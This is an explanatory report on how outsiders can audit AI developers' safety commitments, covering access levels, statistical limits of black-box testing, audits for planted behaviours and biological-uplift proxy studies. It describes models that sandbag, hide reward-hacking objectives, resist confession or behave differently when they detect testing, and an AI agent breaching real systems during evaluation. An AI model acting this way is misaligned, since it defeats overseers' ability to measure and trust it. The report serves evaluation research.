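# Auditing AI safety commitments that outsiders cannot test directly

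## Safety commitments and the two obstacles to testing them

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about what its models can do, how it safeguards them, or how the company will act. The highest-stakes commitments concern help with biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and theft of the models themselves. Customers, researchers and governments have an interest in whether developers keep these promises, but they can rarely run the tests that would settle the question. Some tests would do harm or break the law, and others need access that only the developer can give.

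### What developers have promised

In July 2023 the US government secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Under the White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to have their own staff and outsiders attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), including ways a model could lower the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, by limiting access to staff who need it and running a programme to detect insider threats. Finally, they agreed to publish the safety tests of each significant new model, but to publish dangerous-capability results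 only as far as is responsible. This limit is sensible, but it makes the most worrying results the least likely to be published.

Sixteen organisations went further at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later counted twenty signatories. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial archived copy of the text, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and will not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. The signatories promise to be open with the public about this, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They agree to share the withheld details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

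Signatories were also to publish safety frameworks. In its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026 and includes rules for Risk Reports, in which the company argues, with evidence, that the risk from its models is at a stated level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous ability, including biological and chemical capabilities. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a second framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU, and kept the first as the foundation. By August it was rewriting the first, according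 to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

An evaluator therefore has to specify the version and date of a promise before testing it. Vague wording is another difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers' frameworks, found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them.

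### One commitment, four claims

A typical commitment can be summarized as "we will not release a model that gives significant weapons uplift without adequate safeguards." Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful or dual-use task with the model than with other available resources, such as a search engine or a textbook. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only after it had implemented the safeguards for that level. The typical commitment is too broad to test as a whole, but it can be divided into four safety claims, each a single statement that evidence could support or refute.

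One claim is about whether the model can give significant uplift. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a capability threshold as a specific ability that may pose unacceptable risk without effective mitigation. The most the model can do is what matters, because a determined misuser will look for it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes company tests that aim to bring out a model's full capabilities, an effort known as elicitation.

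The safeguards are training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, filters that screen prompts and answers, and monitoring of how people use the model. The claim is that together they stop misuse, including by people who work hard to get around them.

The internal-process claim is that the company's staff ran the tests properly before release, that the responsible people saw the results, and that the decision followed from them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), for example, states that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage of deployment and that the company monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. Questioning the model cannot show whether either statement is true.

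Even good safeguards protect the public only while the model's weights are secure, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters and train the refusals away. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Outsiders cannot check that number or what remains unfixed.

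The original sentence is a conditional: if the model gives significant uplift, then adequate safeguards are in place at release. A developer can meet it by releasing a model that doesn't give significant uplift or by adequately safeguarding one that does. To prove a breach, an outsider has to show both that the released model gives significant uplift and that its safeguards were inadequate. A successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) is not enough, because the answer might be no more useful than information in a library book. Sometimes the developer itself confirms that the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks: with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a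 person guiding each step. After that finding, the dispute could only be about the safeguards.

### The two obstacles

The most direct test of weapons uplift would be to give people the model and see whether they make a weapon. Nobody may run that test, even with the developer's permission. Milder tests can also do damage. In July 2026 an AI agent compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the incident to its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced refusals for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic later found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

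The other obstacle is access. Even a harmless and legal test may require an unreleased model, a file or an interview that only the developer can provide. This obstacle disappears if the developer agrees to provide it or a law compels it to. Security is a special case because the developer's consent removes both obstacles. Breaking into a company's servers is a crime unless the company permits it, and companies routinely hire professionals to do it.

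| Claim | Would the decisive test do harm or break the law? | Does it need access the developer controls? | What an outsider can do today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Yes: it would mean making a weapon | Yes: a version without refusals, before release | Set safer substitute tasks for the released model |
| Safeguards | In part: a successful attack can yield harmful instructions | In part: the public can query the released model but not inspect its filters | Try to get round the safeguards, within the terms of use |
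| Internal process | No | Yes: records and staff | Compare the company's public documents |
| Security | Yes, without the owner's permission | Yes: systems and security records | Report flaws through a bounty scheme, where one covers them |

Both obstacles apply fully to the ability and security claims. Only the second applies to internal process, so a willing developer could open it to inspection with no danger to the public beyond the risk of leaks. Outsiders can currently test only the safeguards of a released model directly, and only as users encounter them, with the model and filters working as a unit.

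### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. For example, she might submit five hundred chemistry questions and count the refusals and correct answers. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, so she can see whether a dangerous answer was a close second choice or an unlikely one.

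White-box access opens the whole model to the evaluator, including its weights, its activations (the internal signals while it processes a prompt) and its gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output. She could fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of compliance, to see what knowledge its refusals had hidden. Outside-the-box access covers material surrounding the model, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results. With this access, she might read the developer's record of the same chemistry test and find out how hard its staff had tried.

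Casper and colleagues add an intermediate form, "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any process they like on the model through an interface but cannot copy its weights. In their scheme, fine-tuning requires at least this level of access, while other researchers count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. Because researchers define these labels differently, an audit is more useful if it lists the operations the evaluators could perform than if it gives only the label.

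Outside-the-box access differs in kind from the other three types of access. An evaluator with all of a model's weights and gradients still could not tell whether a safety committee met before release.

### Three levels of access under the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not specify what counts as appropriate. In the January 2026 preprint *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels, each combining model access, information about the model and time to test it. They match these levels to three standards in the Code.

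- Access Level 1 corresponds to "best practice". Evaluators get black-box access before release, including versions from different points in training, a version without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, and the ability to switch the filters off. They also get the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a list of safeguards, and assertions about what internal tests found. They have at least 20 business days. The level might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
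- Access Level 2 corresponds to "the state of the art". It adds grey-box access: fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, control over how the model selects its words, and the filters' responses to each prompt. Evaluators receive a detailed description of how the company ran its own tests. The level might suit a model with a significant jump in ability.
- Access Level 3 corresponds to "more innovative" methods. It adds white-box access, full internal reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act, and the rules on which employees can reach the model. Evaluators have more than 20 business days. It might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

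The match with the Code is the authors' interpretation, and they concede that the Code can be read in other ways. The summary labels are also less precise than the lists they summarize. Level 1 is labeled as "minimal" information, but its list includes the design and measured performance of the safety filters, which the same authors elsewhere class as "substantial".

Even the lowest level requires more access than evaluators have often had. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. They still consider Level 2 "clearly within reach", because they think it unlikely to pose significant security risks and expect existing technical and legal safeguards to address most of the remaining risks.

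### Why ability tests need a helpful-only model

A helpful-only model is a version of a model without refusal training or output filters. Ability tests often need one because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. Suppose an evaluator puts 100 hazardous questions to a public model, which refuses 80 and answers 15 of the other 20 correctly. The model might be able to answer anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent of the questions correctly. A helpful-only version would answer most of the 80 and narrow that range.

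The public interface does not offer this version because it would be a better tool for misuse than the product. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help with a cyberattack. Public interfaces also limit the rate of queries, which can leave too few answers for a sound statistical result, and they open only on release, when a commitment not to release has already been kept or broken. The preprint interprets the Code as requiring signatories to let external evaluators use the versions with the fewest safety mitigations for monitoring after release, and infers that the same should hold for full assessments before release.

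An evaluator can use a helpful-only model to assess ability, but to test the safeguards she needs the product exactly as customers receive it. If a developer publishes only the safeguarded product's scores, the underlying model may look weaker than it is. Even with refusals removed, an evaluator can still underestimate the model if she uses poor prompts or has too little time.

### Reasons for withholding access, and for granting it

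Developers have commercial reasons to refuse access. An evaluator can work out details of a model's size and architecture from word probabilities alone. The methods for selecting training data are valuable to competitors, and evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Providing access also takes staff time and can delay releases. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google argued instead that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

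Security is the more serious objection, because a leak could harm people outside the company. A list of working jailbreaks or a set of filter thresholds would help an attacker, and stolen weights would help far more. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists states among the possible attackers of a remote evaluation. Privacy is another objection. The paper also describes tests that reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, or partly reconstruct it. Evaluators need such tests to check whether a model leaks personal information, but could also use them to extract that information.

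Charnock and colleagues argue that access reduces both the number of dangerous abilities missed by shallow tests and the number of false alarms raised by rushed ones. Outsiders also have less reason than the developer to report only favourable runs. To limit leaks, Charnock and colleagues list interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers, supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire, and confidentiality agreements. Much of the support for these measures comes from other industries, and a comparison with bank inspections is weak evidence of how well they would stop a state from stealing weights. The risk of leaks is a much stronger objection to white-box access than to letting a vetted evaluator read test records on the company's premises, although records of weapons tests can also contain hazardous details.

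Developers have allowed somewhat more outside testing since their first promises. In April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed to let the UK institute test models before release had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. OpenAI and Anthropic have since given the UK institute and its US counterpart several versions of their safety filters to attack. Mathur reports that in December 2026 Amodei called for laws that would require independent testing and place evaluators inside companies with employee-like access. He proposes government agencies and licensed organisations as the testers, so a researcher without a licence would still have only the public interface.

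## What querying a model from outside can and cannot establish

Whether a tester can prove or refute a claim by querying a model depends on how the claim is worded. If the claim is that the model never gives a harmful answer, a single harmful answer refutes it, provided the tester can reproduce the answer and show that it is harmful. Harmless answers cannot prove the claim, however many the tester collects, because an untried prompt may still produce a harmful one. As Casper and colleagues note, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

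Claims about ability follow the same pattern. If a developer claims that its model cannot find unknown flaws in well-protected software, a tester can refute the claim by getting the model to find one. The tester has to rule out luck, though. A model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so one correct answer is weak evidence of ability, while a working exploit is very unlikely to appear by chance.

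Many safety claims allow for some failures. A single failure does not disprove a claim that safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of harmful requests, so a tester has to count failures to judge the claim.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a tester sends n independent requests of the same kind. The chance that all n answers are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 per cent and n is 3,000, this chance is just under 5 per cent, and it is lower for any higher failure rate. After 3,000 clean answers, the tester can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent.

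Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Medical researchers use it for complications that have not yet occurred in a trial, a practice that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces to papers from the 1990s.

| Clean queries | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows in a million similar requests |
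|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column gives the highest number compatible with the test, and the true number may be zero. If the tester sees some failures, she needs the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval. One failure in 3,000 queries raises the upper bound to about 0.16 per cent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when harmful answers are rare, the lower bound is often zero, so the test cannot show that a problem exists either.

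Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind by comparing two hypotheses, one with twice the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and the test has 520 prompts, the same number as the public AdvBench set of harmful prompts, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the worse hypothesis as under the better one. Someone who began with even odds should still give the worse hypothesis a 44 per cent chance.

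Benchmarks are much more informative about common failures. If the worse rate is 1 per cent, 458 clean prompts shift the odds tenfold. For failures rarer than about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot halve the odds. Kaur concludes that if a catastrophic risk is this rare, evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. She doesn't claim that any particular weapons risk is this rare, because nobody has measured the rates well.

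She also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. She calculates that it is 1.4 times as strong with 520 prompts and a failure rate of 1 per cent under the worse hypothesis. That rate would produce about five failures on average, so seeing only one already favours the safer hypothesis.

Published results often omit information needed for these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers. An OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at one task. An Anthropic figure counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. In a Google report on Gemini, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on difficulty. None of these counts can serve directly as n. A "0%" reported without a denominator may not mean zero failures, since the developer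 may have rounded down.

### When the bound fails

The rule of three assumes that the queries are independent. If a tester writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times, a model that handles one wording of a question safely will probably handle most of the others safely too. The usual correction divides the number of queries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of queries in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) applied it to repeated audits of the same model. If ρ is 0.5, the tester's 3,000 queries are equivalent to about 59 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. The tester can't estimate ρ from a run without failures, so she has to assume a value.

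Grading errors also weaken the bound. If the person or program grading the answers misses half of the harmful ones, the upper bound doubles.

The queries must also resemble real use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow, though a driver in a snowy region meets it on almost every trip. In general, if the feature that triggers a failure appears in a fraction ε of test queries, a tester needs about 3/ε queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A trigger that appears in one test query per million would therefore require about three million queries.

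Srivastava also derives a minimum error for estimates of real-world risk. Suppose a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 test queries but in a fifth of real conversations, and the model always fails when it appears. After 3,000 random test queries, any estimate of the real failure rate will be wrong by almost five percentage points on average in the worst case. A tester can sometimes do better by choosing her queries. Srivastava proves that this does not help if triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs, but a tester can think of a trigger like snow and test for it. The proof therefore applies better to triggers that nobody could guess than to ordinary gaps in a test set.

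A developer can change the filters, the system prompt or the model itself without changing the product name, so a test that found no problems in the old version is weak evidence about the new one. Customers may also connect the model to tools and private files that the tester never had.

The most serious difficulty arises when a model can tell a test from real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites growing evidence that sufficiently capable models can recognise red-teaming and suppress bad behaviour during it, and argues that an absence of failures is then no longer strong evidence of robustness. More queries may not help if the model's answers all depend on whether it has classified the conversation as a test, because 3,000 acceptable answers may then reflect one classification rather than 3,000 separate successes. Such a model could pass a black-box audit of any length,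 whether it behaves differently under test by accident or by design.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a tester gets a model to do and the most that it can do. Missing tools, too few attempts, refusals and poor prompts all widen the gap, so a score on an ability test is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

A larger sample does not close the gap. The 3/n bound limits how often a model gives a dangerous answer to one kind of prompt, but another kind might work every time. Kaur makes the same distinction with likelihoods. If a procedure has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, one reproduced dangerous answer multiplies by 100 the odds that some method can draw out such an answer. A clean run, however long, leaves those odds almost unchanged.

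A failed attack is stronger evidence of safety when the attack succeeds much more often against unsafe models than against safe ones. Kaur gives an example with invented rates, in which an attack succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed attempt is then as much evidence of safety as passing about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a benchmark where unsafe models fail once in 1,000 prompts and safe ones half as often. If the attack succeeded against 90 per cent of both kinds, its failure would be no evidence either way. A developer that reports only how often an attack succeeded therefore leaves out how well the attack distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones, which readers need to interpret the result.

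In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to score below their true ability on some tests, then measured the gap. Better prompting did not reliably restore the missing performance, but training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored it fully in every one of these models. They caution that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. The same training also improved some ordinary models, so an improvement does not prove that a model had been concealing ability.

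An outsider can use this method only if the developer offers fine-tuning and allows it for the task she is testing. With ordinary queries, she can report the best performance she obtained and how hard she tried, but not an upper limit on what the model can do.

### Is black-box access enough?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) proposes treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor turns the requirement into a measurable limit, such as a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent. She then chooses a presumption, either that the system complies or that it does not, and decides how often she is willing to reject it when it is true. She also states her assumptions about how the evidence is produced, for example that her queries come from the same mix as real use. She rejects the presumption only if the evidence would be very unlikely were the presumption true.

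Whether the auditor presumes compliance or non-compliance can decide the result. Suppose she sends 3,000 independent queries and accepts a 5 per cent risk of error. If she presumes compliance, she needs at least seven failures to find a breach. If she presumes non-compliance, the developer passes only with no failures. With one to six failures, she would therefore find no breach under the first presumption but would not pass the developer under the second.

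Cen and Alur's main example is a New York City law on hiring software, Local Law 144. City rules call for enough data to make a bias audit "statistically significant", but do not specify whether the auditor should presume the software is fair or unfair. A significance test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. If the auditor presumes that the software is fair, and it is, she should not expect a significant result however much data she collects. This presumption gives companies a reason to release as little data as possible, since an auditor with ten clean results has no grounds to reject it. Presuming the software is unfair encourages disclosure, because the company needs evidence to clear itself.

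Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. They compare it with access to the training data, the training procedure and the untrained architecture. Developers can produce many different models from the same data, procedure or architecture, so an auditor cannot tell from any of these how a particular model behaves. Querying lets an auditor test the actual system, including in situations that have not yet occurred. It also reveals few trade secrets and works on any architecture.

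A model that recognises tests can behave differently during them, so the paper goes too far in calling black-box results guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. It does acknowledge that queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether its staff followed good practice, and that some audits need more access.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to search, so testers rely on their own ideas about which prompts matter and miss failures they did not imagine. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for an attack directly. She can also attack the model's internal signals, which may expose faults that are hard to reach through text. Outsiders can get some of this benefit from open models. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed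 models by using gradients to attack open ones, then trying the same attacks on the closed models.

Internal access might also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which queries cannot. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to a user's politics. Many even-handed answers would not settle whether it does. If a classifier trained on the model's internal signals could not tell whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence that the model does not adjust its answers on that basis. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are imperfect. Srivastava likewise finds that white-box testing can overcome the limits on queries, but his proof assumes samples from real use and a probe (a detector that reads the model's internals) of known accuracy, and auditors often have neither.

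The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Both say that queries are useful but not always enough, and that some questions require information about the developer's conduct. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because they focus on different kinds of claims. Cen and Alur's main example concerns average rates for groups of job applicants, which an auditor can estimate from a representative sample. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with worst cases, where the auditor needs to find the most harmful answer that any prompt can produce. Sampling can show only that this answer is at least as harmful as the worst one found, and that limit matters for commitments about weapons, which mostly concern worst cases.

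### Searches for planted behaviour

Researchers can measure how well auditors do by planting a behaviour in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it.

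Taylor and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, set auditors a harder problem. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The other three performed normally, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals, but they could not train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones as underperforming.

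In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few demonstrations. They identified the underperforming model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. An earlier trial with simpler models had gone better. Prompting and transcripts were mostly enough, although the auditors missed one underperforming model. The study covered only ten models and one team of auditors across both games, so it cannot provide reliable detection rates. It does show that access to a model's internals does not guarantee a correct answer, and that false accusations can be as much of a problem as missed faults.

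AuditBench gives firmer numbers because its auditor is an AI agent that can repeat each audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained all the models not to confess. The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

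| Tools added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a second AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
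| Adjusting internal signals to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools were black-box, which seems to count against Casper and colleagues' argument, but the experiment does not settle what white-box access is worth. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but on models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One reason is that the agent used its tools badly. For example, the honesty adjustment often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. A more capable agent or a human expert might get more from the same access.

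The results are even less encouraging for an outsider with only a chat window. The three successful techniques count as black-box, but they require control over the text format, which a public chat product may not provide. The success rate for ordinary chat is 35.5 per cent. The effect of the second AI is also an elicitation gap in practice, since the same techniques found far more when something else generated the prompts.

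These rates can be used to estimate how much a failed search should lower an auditor's suspicion. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour of this kind, and her method would find it 35.5 per cent of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance falls only to 39 per cent. With the best tool in the table, it falls to 30 per cent. Both figures assume that she would never report a behaviour in a clean model. AuditBench cannot test this assumption because all of its models had planted behaviours, and any false alarms would make a failed search less informative. She also cannot simply repeat the search and multiply the miss rates, because a method that misses a behaviour once is likely to miss it again.

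Queries work much better on small models with well-defined inputs. Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke from 25 facts about a patient, then made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. One flaw made the model underestimate the risk for a subgroup of patients. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each copy three times, seeing only the copy's predictions, and found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. When the researchers also gave it the weights of two unflawed models, its descriptions of them were hardly more accurate.

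The task avoided most of the difficulties of auditing a language model. Each answer was a single number, and the flaws were not rare, because each planted subgroup contained between 6 and 13 per cent of the training patients. Even so, the auditor reported many problems besides the planted ones. The researchers could check 1,089 reports, and 60 per cent of these failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15 per cent of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A simple program that the researchers wrote with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws.

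## Substitute tasks and human trials for weapons uplift

The claim "this model does not help a novice build a biological weapon" is about what a person can do with the model, so the model's answers alone cannot settle it. Evaluators cannot ask novices to build a weapon, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer but should require the same skills. These range from exam questions to weeks of laboratory work with harmless materials. More realistic proxies require fewer assumptions about how test results carry over to building a weapon, but they take longer and cost more. Many proxies also don't compare people who have the model with people who don't, which is necessary to measure uplift.

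*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), from Los Alamos National Laboratory, lists what a good proxy task needs. Above all, it must be safe even when a beginner gets it wrong. It should be "resolving", meaning that hardly anyone can complete it without the model, because the model can't raise the success rate of people who would succeed anyway. It should represent what a particular kind of attacker, with particular resources, would have to do. It should divide into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one, and its results should come from measurements rather than an observer's opinion.

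Making a test safer tends to make it less representative. Many question sets, for example, replace notorious pathogens with ordinary ones. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, argue that this may misstate a model's ability, because the public information the model learned from differs between the two kinds of organism. The error could go in either direction.

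### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, usually with an answer key. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of eight developers for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological risk tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Three public sets were the most common. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy contains textbook-like questions about hazardous knowledge. LAB-Bench covers general research skills, such as reading figures and spotting errors in written procedures. The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong, and its questions are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. Virologists averaged only 22.1 per cent on questions from their own specialties. Ho and Berg consider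 this test by far the most informative of the three.

A low score is fairly easy to interpret, because a model that cannot answer the questions cannot pass the answers on to a novice, provided the testers tried hard enough to get them. A high score is harder to interpret, because the novice would also have to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and carry out the advice by hand. Benchmarks could therefore support a developer's claim while models scored below experts, but METR (2026) reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Developers can no longer get much reassurance from these tests.

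Newer benchmarks are designed to resemble laboratory work more closely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw data from routine experiments. Older tests often use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may leave out the failures and ambiguous images of daily work. A model that reads raw data well could plausibly help a beginner find out why an experiment failed, but the benchmark does not measure this because no beginners take part.

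Ackerman and colleagues' set has 1,010 open-ended prompts with no answer key. In a pilot, 15 specialists rated one model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty and safety, and estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept each answer. This method captures more than multiple choice does, but experts' guesses about how users behave are a weak substitute for observing them.

### Computer-based tasks with novices

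In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer coding and design problems, usually one each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI access could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers.

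With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline figure of "4.16 times as accurate" (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and they grow faster than the chance itself. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices' accuracy rose from 5.1 to 27.7 per cent, above the experts' 22.2 per cent. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

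This is good evidence that models can help beginners with biology tasks that end in a written answer. It is relevant to weapons only if those tasks are what stops beginners from making them, and the study did not test the work that follows. The trial's design also weakens the evidence, because the results for the written and multiple-choice benchmarks come from ten people and all participants knew whether they had a model.

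The exception was a long virology design problem, on which participants without models scored 58.2 per cent and those with models 53.4 per cent. Everyone had received the main scientific paper on the method, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this made the task one of reading the literature rather than searching for it. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by models make this result less reliable. If the explanation is right, though, part of the uplift on other tasks may come from faster searching for information that a patient person could find without a model.

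The novices scored 42.2 per cent on LAB-Bench using the models, while the best model working alone scored 60.5 per cent, so they did not get everything they could from the models. A trial with inexperienced users therefore has its own elicitation gap and may understate what people will manage once they know the tools better.

### Expert red-teaming and planning trials

In expert red-teaming, a specialist questions the model as someone trying to misuse it might, and judges whether the answers would work. Brent and McKelvey (2025) held extended dialogues with three models from 2024 for *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation. They report that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a dangerous virus and conclude that models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

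A specialist questioning a model can follow up on vague answers and catch errors that an answer key would miss. But she also knows what to ask, which weakens any inference about what a novice could get from the model. Without a comparison group, these dialogues show what the model will provide but not how much it helps someone who already has search engines and textbooks.

In a planning trial, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for acquiring biological weapons. Some had only the internet, while others had a version of Claude without its usual protections. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), people using Claude 4 models, particularly Claude Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer of the errors that expert graders considered important. Anthropic then activated stronger protections for Claude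 Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

Writing a plan is a more realistic proxy than answering questions, because the plan's author has to make many decisions that fit together. But an evaluator who infers danger from a good plan must still assume that its author could obtain the materials, do the practical work and persist through failures.

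### Laboratory trials with harmless materials

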